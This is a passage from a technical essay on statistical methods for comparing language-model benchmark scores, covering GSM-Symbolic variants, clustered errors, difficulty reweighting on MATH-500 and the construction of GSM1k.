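Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop in accuracy with a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 set scores with the score on the originals. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of that average is 3.4/√50, or 0.5 points, so the drop of 5.9 points is about 12 times the standard error. But the test treats the score on the originals as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions. This is defensible if the claim is only about those 100 problems, but it isn't enough to show that the originals had leaked, because a lucky choice of names and numbers could also have raised the score.

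Ivanova and colleagues instead used Fisher's exact test, which compares two shares from independent samples. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The two-sided results match a calculation that treats all 5,000 variants as independent, an assumption that has little effect because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 originals. A more serious weakness is that the test ignores the pairing of each original with variants of the same template. A paired comparison removes the error due to the mix of easy and hard templates, because the originals and variants share that mix.

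The published figures allow a simple paired test. If nothing special distinguishes the originals, each is just one more variant of its template, and the 100 originals make up a fifty-first set. The drop then has a standard error of

$$SE_{\text{drop}}=SD_{\text{sets}}\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{50}}.$$

For Phi-2, the standard error of the drop is 3.6 points, compared with 5.0 for independent samples, and the drop of 11.6 points gives p = 0.002. For Phi-3.5-mini, the drop of 5.9 points is 1.7 standard errors, with p = 0.09. Eight of the 25 models did significantly worse on this test, more than Fisher's test found, but most of the individual drops could still be due to chance.

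Some rows of the published table are also doubtful. In five pairs, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the variants, which suggests someone copied one row into the other. Two of the four significant results in Fisher's test depend on such rows. These were Gemma-7b's apparent fall from 50% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b's apparent rise from 61% to 74.6%. Without the ten duplicated rows, four of the remaining 15 models did significantly worse on the variants, according to the paired test.

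Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled part of this by running 20 of the open models again. Gemma-7b's drop shrank to 0.3 points, and Llama3-8b's apparent gain became a loss of 7.6 points. Because they had every answer, they could use a cluster bootstrap, which keeps each template's original question and its 50 variants together as one block. Each resample contains 100 blocks, some drawn more than once.

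Resampling the 5,000 answers one by one would treat them as unrelated, the same mistake that gives a standard error of 0.6 points. Keeping the original question in the block also preserves the pairing.

Długosz and colleagues fitted a mixed model to each of 2,000 resamples. This is a regression in which each template has its own difficulty and a single term measures the effect of being a variant. Eight of the 20 AI models did significantly worse on the variants, in line with the simple paired test. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Its score fell from 60% to 39.7%, and its odds of a correct answer on a variant were about a quarter of those on the original.

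In the original table, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants, as did 19 of 20 in the 2026 rerun, where the average drop was 5.3 points. Many of these models are closely related, so counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate the pattern. Ivanova and colleagues therefore chose two sets of seven less closely related models, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest. To each set they applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the falls outrank the rises. The p-values were 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. Ivanova and colleagues call the evidence of a general decline weak.

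The models' shared decline on the variants is good evidence that the 100 original questions were easier for them, but it does not show why. If the originals happen to contain convenient numbers, all the models will do worse on the variants. Testing more models would not rule this out, because every model answers the same 100 originals.

### Were the variants harder?

Models could score higher on the original questions because those questions leaked into training data, or because they use smaller numbers. The example template in Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper comes from a problem about a child's toys, in which the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original problem.

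Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this change would lower the accuracy of a model that always chose the right steps. From the results on plain additions, they predicted the chance of getting all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with a smaller range that included the original values. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template cannot show how much of the overall decline comes from arithmetic, but it shows that the variants were not necessarily equal in difficulty to the originals. Any new question set meant to match an old one could have the same problem.

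Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that the range of numbers does not increase significantly and stays where models calculate reliably. In the written solutions of Gemma2-9b-it, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But over four calculations, this small difference compounds, and the chance of making no mistake is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. That gap of about two points is a noticeable part of a typical drop in accuracy, though far less than the 7.9 points reported for this model.

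With all the questions available, Długosz and colleagues found that the variants did contain larger numbers. The cumulative distributions of the two sets differ by up to 12 percentage points. When they added number size to their regression, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They say the larger numbers account for significance in these cases, but the adjustment removed only between a fifth and a half of the effect in these models, measured in log odds. For Gemma-2b, the odds ratio between variants and originals moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, while the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08.

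The clearest evidence for an arithmetic problem comes from Phi-2. Its score had dropped 20 points on the variants, but when the researchers asked it to write a short Python program to do the calculation, it scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral did worse on the variants with the original prompt even after the adjustment for larger numbers, and the researchers found no better explanation for this than patterns learned in training.

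### The irrelevant clause

The largest effect in the original paper, on GSM-NoOp, is clear without delicate statistics. One GSM-NoOp problem about picking kiwis adds the irrelevant detail that five of them were smaller than average, and many models subtract the five. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems. For both of their groups of seven models, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.016, the lowest value it can produce with seven models.

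How to interpret the large drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp is less certain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so a model wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 variants, ten from each template. The study calculated intervals by resampling the 100 templates. Accuracy also fell sharply on the 945 usable problems. A second model then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, which left only 117 problems. On these, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops differed significantly from zero.

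With 117 questions, the standard error of a score is at most 4.6 points, so the test can rule out a drop of 30 points but not a drop of a few points. The filter may also have made the problems easier, because one language model selected clauses that another would also classify as irrelevant. When a second judge kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, scores again did not drop significantly. The result suggests that much of the original effect came from clauses that a reasonable reader might think were relevant.

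The models of 2024 therefore did somewhat worse as a group on the variants, and much worse when the problems contained distracting clauses, as originally reported. But the evidence does not support the claim that most individual models declined significantly, and the variation between sets is largely what would be expected by chance. The two declines that remain do not show that the models cannot reason, because larger numbers and ambiguous clauses could also cause them.

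### Clusters in other benchmarks

Many benchmarks contain clusters that are less obvious than templates. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on the reading tests DROP and RACE-H, where each passage is a cluster, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error equals the benchmark's size divided by its effective sample size.

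| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

For MGSM, 1.88² is about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. This is more than the 250 underlying problems, because a model that solves a problem in English does not always solve it in Swahili. The implied correlation between two versions of one problem is only about 0.28. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample, because it has more questions per passage and those questions are more closely related.

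To compare two models on clustered questions, the analyst applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each question. This often cancels part of the clustering, because a hard passage tends to lower both models' scores.

These formulas need a reasonable number of clusters. The ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors either side assumes that the variation between clusters is known, but a handful of clusters gives only a rough estimate, which tends to be too low. With five clusters of equal size, the interval's coverage is about 85% even if the cluster averages are normally distributed, compared with close to 95% for 100 clusters. When answers are marked right or wrong, a perfect score also makes the clustered standard error zero.

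Bowyer and colleagues tested this in simulations and found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, contained the true accuracy too rarely when data were few. They know of no ready-made non-Bayesian interval that solves the problem, and propose a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each cluster has its own accuracy and all the clusters share a common average:

$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad y_{i,t}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

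Here θ is the model's overall accuracy, θₜ is its accuracy on cluster t, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation between answers in a cluster is 1/(1 + d), so a large d makes them nearly independent and a small d makes them almost all right or almost all wrong. The prior for θ is uniform, and the prior for d is a Gamma distribution with an average of 1.

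The interval comes from weighted draws from the prior, as in the paired comparison of two models, but here each draw is a pair of θ and d. The interval therefore accounts for uncertainty about the correlation, which the clustered standard error treats as known. It also keeps a sensible width when every answer is correct.

Only the hierarchical model came close to its stated coverage at every sample size in the simulation. The simulated data matched the model's prior, as in the other tests. When the data did not match the prior, coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the methods based on the normal curve. The hierarchical model is the safer choice for a benchmark with five or ten passages, but the clustered standard error or the cluster bootstrap is usually enough for the 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic.

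## MATH-500: comparing subjects of unequal size and difficulty

Some GSM-Symbolic variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, so a model could score lower on them without reasoning any worse. Comparing a model's accuracy in two subjects can mislead in a similar way, because one subject may contain more hard questions than the other. Each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is labelled with one of seven subjects and one of five difficulty levels, which helps an analyst allow for this.

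### What the 500 questions contain

According to systems-analysis.ru's encyclopedia article *MATH-500*, OpenAI researchers drew the 500 problems uniformly at random from the 5,000 test problems in the MATH dataset for a 2023 paper. Leading models have since saturated the test, so their scores can't show which subjects are harder for them. GPT-4o scored 60.3% and OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached 97.3% in 2025, which leaves 13 or 14 mistakes across seven subjects. The smallest subject has 38 questions, and even a perfect score on it has a Wilson interval from 91% to 100%.

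A weaker model makes enough mistakes for a comparison between subjects. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) proposes a method for correcting a model's errors as it writes, and reports an 8-billion-parameter model's scores with and without the method. Without it, the model solved 144 of the 500 problems.

| Subject | Questions in MATH-500 | Level-5 share in the full test set | 8B model's accuracy | Wilson interval |
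|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 124 | 26% | 45% | 37% to 54% |
| Intermediate algebra | 97 | 31% | 15% | 10% to 24% |
| Prealgebra | 82 | 22% | 43% | 33% to 53% |
| Number theory | 62 | 29% | 18% | 10% to 29% |
| Precalculus | 56 | 25% | 18% | 10% to 30% |
| Geometry | 41 | 28% | 27% | 16% to 42% |
| Counting and probability | 38 | 26% | 16% | 7% to 30% |

The counts by level come from EvalScope's *MATH-500*, a page of documentation for a testing tool.

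| Level | Questions in MATH-500 | 8B model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 65% |
| 2 | 90 | 49% |
| 3 | 105 | 30% |
| 4 | 128 | 20% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 10% |

Each level-5 share in the first table is the subject's level-5 count from *MathChat* (2023) divided by its total from *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). *MathChat* leaves out geometry, but Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* gives a total of 1,324 level-5 problems, which implies 132 in geometry. The 2026 paper lists 564 precalculus problems, but the subjects add up to 5,000 only if the number is 546.

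MATH-500's seven subjects and five difficulty levels divide it into 35 cells, with an average of 14 questions each. If counting and probability has the same mix of levels as the whole set, it contains only about three level-1 questions. An analyst could get the exact count for each cell from the dataset's labels. Hochlehnert and colleagues have released the outputs of small models on MATH-500, so an analyst could also calculate their accuracy in each cell.

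The 8B model scored 27 points higher in algebra than in precalculus. This gap has a standard error of 6.8 points and a 95% interval from 14 to 41, so chance is a poor explanation. The 11-point lead of geometry over counting and probability is much weaker evidence of a real difference, with an interval from −7 to 29. Even a gap that chance doesn't readily explain could arise because one subject has a larger share of hard questions than the other.

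### A gap that comes entirely from the mix

In this constructed example, a model is equally good at two subjects, answering 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly in each.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Subject B | 81 of 90 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |

Raw accuracy is 60% in subject A and 80% in subject B, a gap of 20 ± 17 points (standard error 8.6, p = 0.02). The gap reflects only that three quarters of A's questions are hard, compared with one quarter of B's. New questions with the same mixes would probably show a gap again, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model is weaker in subject A.

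*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this pattern Yule's association paradox: there is a gap in the total but none inside the groups. In the better-known Simpson's paradox, the gap in the total runs opposite to the gap inside the groups. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly in subject A were 95% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, five points higher than in B at both levels. Its expected raw accuracy in A would still be 65%, 15 points behind B. The statistician Edward Simpson described the reversal in 1951, though *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900.

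A recent benchmark provides a real example of a gap that almost disappears. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on writing complete browser games and split its 1,800 requirements into four difficulty levels of 450 each, from "easy" to "extreme". The systems met 39.5% of the easy requirements and 29.3% of the extreme ones, a fall of 10.3 points. However, the requirements came from four groups of tasks, and the fall was very different within each.

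| Group of tasks | Share of all requirements | Easy | Extreme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players' requests, PC | 42% | 18.3% | 20.5% | +2.1 points |
| Players' requests, mobile | 42% | 37.8% | 36.7% | −1.1 points |
| Mechanics from commercial games | 11% | 56.9% | 49.7% | −7.2 points |
| Expert designs | 6% | 72.1% | 72.7% | +0.6 points |

Weighting the four changes by the shares in the second column gives an average fall of only 0.3 points. With the same mix of groups at both levels, the systems would have met 33.7% of the easy requirements and 33.4% of the extreme ones. Most of the original fall occurred because the easy level had more requirements from the groups in which the systems did well. The researchers give no intervals because the requirements share tasks, systems and an automated judge, which makes them far from independent. The 7-point fall for commercial games is based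 on only 20 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Matched sampling

The most direct way to remove the effect of the mix is to compare sets of questions that have the same one. In the constructed example, matched sampling works like this:

1. Choose the target mix, the share of each difficulty level that both sets should have. To keep as many questions as possible, take the smaller of the two subjects' counts at each level. These are 10 easy and 30 hard questions, a mix of 25% and 75%.
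2. Take that many questions at each level from each subject. Subject A contributes all 40 of its questions. Subject B contributes its 30 hard questions and 10 of its 90 easy ones, drawn at random without replacement.
3. Calculate the gap in accuracy between the two matched sets.
4. Repeat the draw many times and average the gaps, so that the result doesn't depend on which 10 easy questions came up.

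On average, a draw of ten easy questions from subject B includes nine that the model answered correctly. B's matched accuracy is then 24 of 40, or 60%, and the gap is zero. The 95% margin is about 20 points either side, wider than the margin of the raw gap.

A different target mix can cost many more questions. If both sets must be half easy and half hard, subject A's ten easy questions limit each set to 20 questions in total. In general, if m_l is the smaller count at level l and w_l is the target share of that level, the largest possible matched set has

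$$N=\min_{l}\frac{m_l}{w_l}$$

questions.

Matched draws can also show how much a result would change through selection alone. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its makers removed questions that too many models in a panel answered correctly. Li compared how models ranked on the remaining MMLU questions with how they ranked on other sets of MMLU questions, matched on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key. The ranking changed more than expected from the matched sets, mainly among models that scored close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, a family that held half the panel's votes.

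### Reweighting

Matched sampling discards 80 of subject B's questions in each draw, although each of them provides some information. Reweighting keeps every question. The analyst calculates accuracy separately at each level and averages the levels with the same weights in both subjects:

$$\hat p_s^{\,w}=\sum_l w_l\,\hat p_{s,l}, \qquad \sum_l w_l=1.$$

Here p̂ with the subscripts s and l is the accuracy in subject s at level l. With weights of 0.25 for easy and 0.75 for hard questions, both subjects get 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, so the gap is again zero. Each level's accuracy has its own variance, and the weights enter squared:

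$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_s^{\,w})=\sum_l w_l^2\,\frac{p_{s,l}(1-p_{s,l})}{n_{s,l}}.$$

Subject A's variance is 0.25² × 0.09/10 + 0.75² × 0.25/30 = 0.00525. For subject B, the term for easy questions is one-ninth as large, and the total is 0.00475. The variances add up to 0.01, so the gap has a standard error of 10 points and a 95% margin of 19.6 points, compared with 20.1 for a single matched draw. Averaging over all possible matched draws gives exactly the reweighted result, so an analyst who only needs the gap has little reason to make the draws.

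Both methods have wide margins because each subject has only 30 hard questions, which contribute 94% of the variance of the reweighted gap. Doubling the hard questions in both subjects would cut the margin from 19.6 to about 14 points, while adding a thousand easy questions to subject B would barely reduce it.

If the measured gap is zero with a margin of error of 20 points, the real gap on questions of equal difficulty could still be 15 points in either direction, so the result is not evidence of a tie.

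### Which population the target mix describes

The choice of weights determines what the adjusted score is an estimate of. The constructed example allows at least four reasonable choices.

| Target mix | Easy and hard shares | Adjusted accuracy in both subjects | 95% margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A's own | 25% and 75% | 60% | 19.6 points |
| Equal shares | 50% and 50% | 70% | 16.0 points |
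| Both subjects pooled | 62.5% and 37.5% | 75% | 15.5 points |
| Subject B's own | 75% and 25% | 80% | 16.0 points |

Using subject A's mix of difficulty levels estimates how the model would do in B if B's questions were as hard as A's. Using B's mix does the reverse. The pooled mix estimates accuracy on a random question from the two subjects combined, and equal shares estimate accuracy on a test that gives each level the same importance. A company that knows what its users ask could use their mix instead, and this will often be the most useful choice.

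In the example the gap is zero at both levels, so it is zero with any mix. Real gaps usually vary by level. If the model scored 10 points higher in A than in B on hard questions and 10 points lower on easy ones, A would lead by 5 points with its own mix and trail by 5 with B's. An analyst could pick the mix that gives the answer they prefer, so it is best to choose the mix before seeing the results and to publish the accuracy at every level.

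In one case Li found, the choice of population determined which of two models scored higher. The benchmark WN18RR tests how well models predict missing links in WordNet, a network of word meanings, and includes 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that fit its definition. On the included meanings, DistMult led ConvE by 0.6 points in AUC, the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. When Li added the excluded meanings as possible answers, ConvE led by 1.0 point. The intervals for both differences excluded zero.

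The excluded meanings are rarer, with a median of two links in the training data compared with four. Li therefore reweighted them to match the benchmark's meanings in number of links. DistMult then led again by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8. ConvE's advantage therefore seems to depend on rare words. It matters to someone who needs links for all of WordNet, and much less to someone who works with common words. ConvE and DistMult were also the only pair of models out of 15 whose order reversed, and the intervals were not adjusted for the number of pairs tested.

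### Forty questions against four hundred

Reweighting deals with an unequal mix. Unequal size is a different matter and needs no correction, because the standard error formula already accounts for it. If two subjects have n₁ and n₂ questions and similar accuracy, the comparison is as precise as one with the same number of questions, n*, in each:

$$\frac{2}{n^*}=\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}, \qquad n^*=\frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

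For 40 questions against 400, this gives 32,000/440, or about 73. Comparing subjects with 40 and 400 questions is therefore about as precise as comparing two subjects with 73 each, although it uses 440 questions instead of 146. Even an unlimited number of questions in the larger subject would only raise the equivalent to 80 each.

Cutting the larger subject down to the size of the smaller one, which some analysts do to make the comparison look fair, loses information. At 50% accuracy in both subjects, the standard error of the gap is 8.3 percentage points for 40 questions against 400, and 11.2 for 40 against 40. Discarding questions helps only when it changes the mix of questions, and even then reweighting usually achieves the same mix with a smaller standard error.

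Comparing accuracy on MATH-500's 38 counting and probability questions with accuracy on its 124 algebra questions is about as precise as comparing two subjects with 58 questions each. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) used 200 MATH problems, with only 19 each in geometry and in counting and probability. A model that solves about half of 19 problems has a Wilson interval 41 points wide. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) reports that one model beat another by 83.3% to 66.7% in probability, and calls this a relative advantage of 24.9%. The scores equal 5/6 and 4/6, so the lead may be a single question.

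### Levels with few questions or none

If subject A had no easy questions, reweighting its questions couldn't show how the model does on easy questions in A. Li makes the same point about benchmarks that exclude part of a population by a fixed rule. The excluded units had no chance of selection, so they can't be represented no matter how the remaining units are weighted.

If one subject has no questions at a given level, the safest option is to drop that level from both subjects and state that the result applies only to the levels they share. Another option is to merge the level with a neighbouring one, such as levels 1 and 2 of MATH-500. This keeps all the questions but can bring back some of the difference in difficulty, since one subject may have mostly level-1 questions in the merged band and the other mostly level-2.

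When a level has very few questions, its estimated variance can be too low. A model with a 90% chance on each of ten easy questions answers all ten correctly 35% of the time, and the estimated variance at that level is then zero, as for any perfect score. One remedy is to add an invented right answer and an invented wrong answer to each level when calculating its variance. Another is to draw each level's accuracy from its own Beta posterior, combine the draws with the target weights, and take the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) is more cautious and gives no interval for any group with fewer than 20 questions. Most of the 35 cells of MATH-500 would fall below that limit.

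A regression on difficulty helps when there are too many levels, or too many measures of difficulty, to fill every cell. The usual choice for right-or-wrong answers is a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{subject}_i+\gamma\,\text{difficulty}_i.$$

The coefficient β measures the gap in log odds between the subjects at equal difficulty. The regression can estimate accuracy for an empty cell because it assumes that this gap is the same at every difficulty level and that each step in difficulty changes the log odds by the same amount. Neither assumption is easy to check in a cell without data.

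*Legal Research Bench* (2026) used this approach with 13 models. The odds of fully answering a question it classed as "reconciliation" were 0.60 times the odds for other questions. Reconciliation questions might have had longer marking schemes or needed more sources, and adjusting for both raised the ratio to 0.68. For a model with a 30% chance on other questions, these ratios imply a 20% chance on reconciliation questions before the adjustment and 23% after it, so most of the disadvantage remained.

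Regression can't make up for a shortage of hard questions. In the constructed example, it gives an odds ratio of 1 between the subjects, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.5. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a hard question in A correctly, its chance in B could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

### The stratified bootstrap

The variance formula is enough for plain accuracy. For other statistics, or for answers with partial credit, an analyst can use a stratified bootstrap, which draws its resamples separately within each level:

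1. From each subject and level, draw as many questions as it contains, with replacement. In the example, this means 10 easy and 30 hard questions from A, and 90 easy and 30 hard from B.
2. Calculate accuracy at each level, apply the target weights and record the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the percentile interval of the gaps.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 40 questions from A without regard to level, so the number of easy questions would vary between resamples, usually from 5 to 15. The ordinary bootstrap suits a claim about raw accuracy on a benchmark of randomly drawn questions, because another draw would have had a different mix of levels. The stratified version suits a benchmark with fixed numbers at each level. In the example, the margin for the raw gap is 16.8 points with the ordinary bootstrap and 15.6 with the stratified one. Stratifying also ensures that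 every resample includes questions from every level, but it doesn't fix the bootstrap's usual weakness on small samples.

Matched sampling also uses random draws, which analysts can easily mistake for a bootstrap. If someone repeats the matched draw from subject B a thousand times, the middle 95% of the gaps run from about −5 to +2.5 points, less than a fifth the width of the correct interval. This range shows only how much the result depends on which 10 of B's 90 easy questions are drawn. The thousand draws are not independent evidence, because they all use the same 30 hard questions from each subject and the same 10 easy questions from A.

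To get a valid interval from matched sampling, the analyst has to resample the original questions within each subject and level, then repeat the matching in each resample. The spread of the gaps across resamples then includes the variation due to which hard questions happened to be in the benchmark.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) corrected a related mistake. It compares deleting a necessary step from a mathematical solution with deleting an unnecessary one, in pairs matched on difficulty, position and length. Earlier intervals came from resampling the pairs as if they were independent, although the same question could occur in several pairs. Zheng replaced them with intervals from 10,000 resamples of whole questions. The matching stayed fixed, so, as Zheng states, the new intervals still leave out the uncertainty about which pairs the procedure would have formed from other questions.

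Matching again in every resample works when difficulty has a few levels with a reasonable number of questions in each. It can fail when difficulty is a continuous score and the analyst matches each question in one subject to the closest question in the other. Abadie and Imbens (2008), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, proved that the standard bootstrap is not valid in general for this kind of matching, even with only one continuous variable and a very large sample. An earlier version of the paper attributes this to the "extreme non-smoothness" of nearest-neighbour matching. A resample contains exact copies of some questions and lacks others, so its pattern of matches differs systematically from that in the original data.

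The result is narrower than the title suggests. Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, showed that the failure comes from using a fixed number of matches for each unit. Under certain conditions, the ordinary bootstrap works if the number of matches grows with the sample. Otsu and Rai (2015), in *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects*, proposed a version that works with a fixed number of matches by resampling the estimator's error terms instead of the units. But these results are all about large samples, and a subject with 40 questions is a small sample. Dividing a continuous difficulty score into three or four levels and reweighting can avoid the problem.

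### Should an analyst adjust for difficulty at all?

Adjusting for difficulty is clearly right when the mix of difficulty levels is an accident of how someone built the test. If the person who wrote subject A's questions happened to like hard ones, another writer's version would have a different mix, and the raw accuracy gap between subjects would depend more on the writers' preferences than on the model's ability. A random sample like MATH-500 can also have an unrepresentative mix by chance. With 38 questions, the share at level 5 could easily be anywhere from 12% to 40% when the true share is 26%. Reweighting each subject to its own mix in the full test set would remove this error.

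The raw score is more useful when difficulty is part of the subject. Precalculus is harder than prealgebra for people as well as for models, and a student who wants help with precalculus will ask precalculus questions. The raw score estimates how often the model will answer those questions correctly. A score adjusted for difficulty would estimate its accuracy on an easier version of precalculus than the one the student is studying.

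The best-known example of Simpson's paradox raises the same issue. In 1973, graduate departments at Berkeley admitted about 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) attributes this gap to men and women applying to different departments. Most applicants to the large departments with high admission rates were men. Adjusting for department is right when asking whether departments favoured men, but wrong when asking how many women got in. It also can't explain why men and women chose different departments.

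Matching on difficulty level accounts for subjects having different mixes of levels, but not for some subjects being harder than others, because MATH's levels are relative to each subject. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced the dataset, explains that level 1 contains a subject's easiest problems for humans and level 5 its hardest. At level 5, for example, matching compares the hardest precalculus problems with the hardest prealgebra problems, which are not equally hard.

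Those differences in the mix are also small. In the full test set, the share of level-5 problems ranges from 22% in prealgebra to 31% in intermediate algebra. The 8B model solved 10% of level-5 problems and 36% of the others, so a 9-point difference in the share of level-5 problems would lower its score by only about 2 points. The actual gap between the two subjects was 27 points. Differences in the mix of levels 1 to 4 could explain some of that gap, but most of it would probably remain. Other models show a similar pattern. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that three small models averaged 60% accuracy in prealgebra and 16% in precalculus, which has about the same share of level-5 problems.

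Results by level can sometimes rule out the mix of levels as the explanation for a difference between subjects, even without results for each subject at each level. The correction method in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* raised the 8B model's accuracy by 34 points in geometry and 7 in precalculus, while its gains at the five levels ranged from 11 to 20 points. If the gain depended only on level, every subject's expected gain would also lie in that range, so the mix can't account for the 27-point difference. Chance might explain at least part of it, because these are the largest and smallest of seven gains and the standard error of their difference is between 8 and 13 points, depending on how many correct answers the method made wrong.

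To compare subjects at equal absolute difficulty, an analyst needs a measure that means the same in every subject, such as the share of other models that answer each question correctly. Adjusting for difficulty this way again changes what the comparison measures. If every model scores low in precalculus, the adjustment removes that shared gap and shows only whether this model is weaker in precalculus than its results in other subjects would suggest. That helps in choosing between models but not in deciding whether to trust one of them with precalculus. Using the model's own answers to define difficulty would be circular, because its failures in a subject would count as evidence that the questions were hard.

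Matching on a poor measure of difficulty also solves only part of the problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that MATH's difficulty levels are the dataset's annotations, not measurements. In OCTAVE, the correlation between a requirement's difficulty rating and the systems' success on it was only −0.12, so matching on the rating would change little. Labels written for people may fit models badly. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 models on quiz topics with 30 questions each, spread over three levels of difficulty. In a pilot comparison, people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. The models did about equally badly at every level on topics where they were weak, so a different mix of levels would hardly have changed their scores on those topics.

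For most readers, raw accuracy and accuracy at each level are more useful together than alone. In the constructed example, users can see from the raw accuracies of 60% and 80% how often the model will be right in each subject if their questions resemble the benchmark's. Developers can see from the accuracies at each level, which are 90% and 50% in both subjects, that the data provide no reason to train the model specifically on subject A.

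## GSM1k and ImageNet-v2: matching on a difficulty that is measured with error

Researchers can also write an entirely new test to check whether a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data. As with the GSM-Symbolic variants, a lower score suggests memorisation only if the new questions are no harder. GSM1k, which uses mathematics problems, and ImageNet-v2, which uses photographs, show how difficult that is to establish.

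### How GSM1k was built

In 2024, the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a new counterpart to the school mathematics test GSM8K. It matched the two tests by estimated number of solution steps (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same estimated number of steps and wrote a new one with that number of steps. The mix of step counts in GSM1k followed GSM8K's.

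The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped every problem on which the two answers differed. That left 1,419, and a quality audit reduced them to 1,375. Their answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team discarded another 170 problems to match the answer sizes, leaving 1,205 in the final test.

The second solver removed a third of the problems. Some were surely faulty, but others may have been sound problems that people often get wrong, so this step could have made GSM1k a little easier than intended.

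Among 63 models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k. The strongest models scored nearly the same on both. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k.

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for a model with 60% accuracy on both tests the 95% margin of the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4\left(\frac{1}{1319}+\frac{1}{1205}\right)}=3.8\text{ points}.$$

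At 90% accuracy it is 2.3 points. By this standard, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better. The published table seems to show 22 significant drops because its p-values are one-tailed but labelled two-tailed.

Few of these individual results are stable. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt, 12 models did significantly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but only five did so with both prompts. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from 3.1 points better on GSM1k to 6.4 points worse, while its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%. The marking script rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, which probably explains the rise. The overall tendency to score lower on GSM1k is more stable, with 52 models doing so with the first prompt and 46 with the second.

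### What the difficulty checks could detect

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks on whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. In the first, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. The researchers conclude that differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain substantial falls in accuracy.

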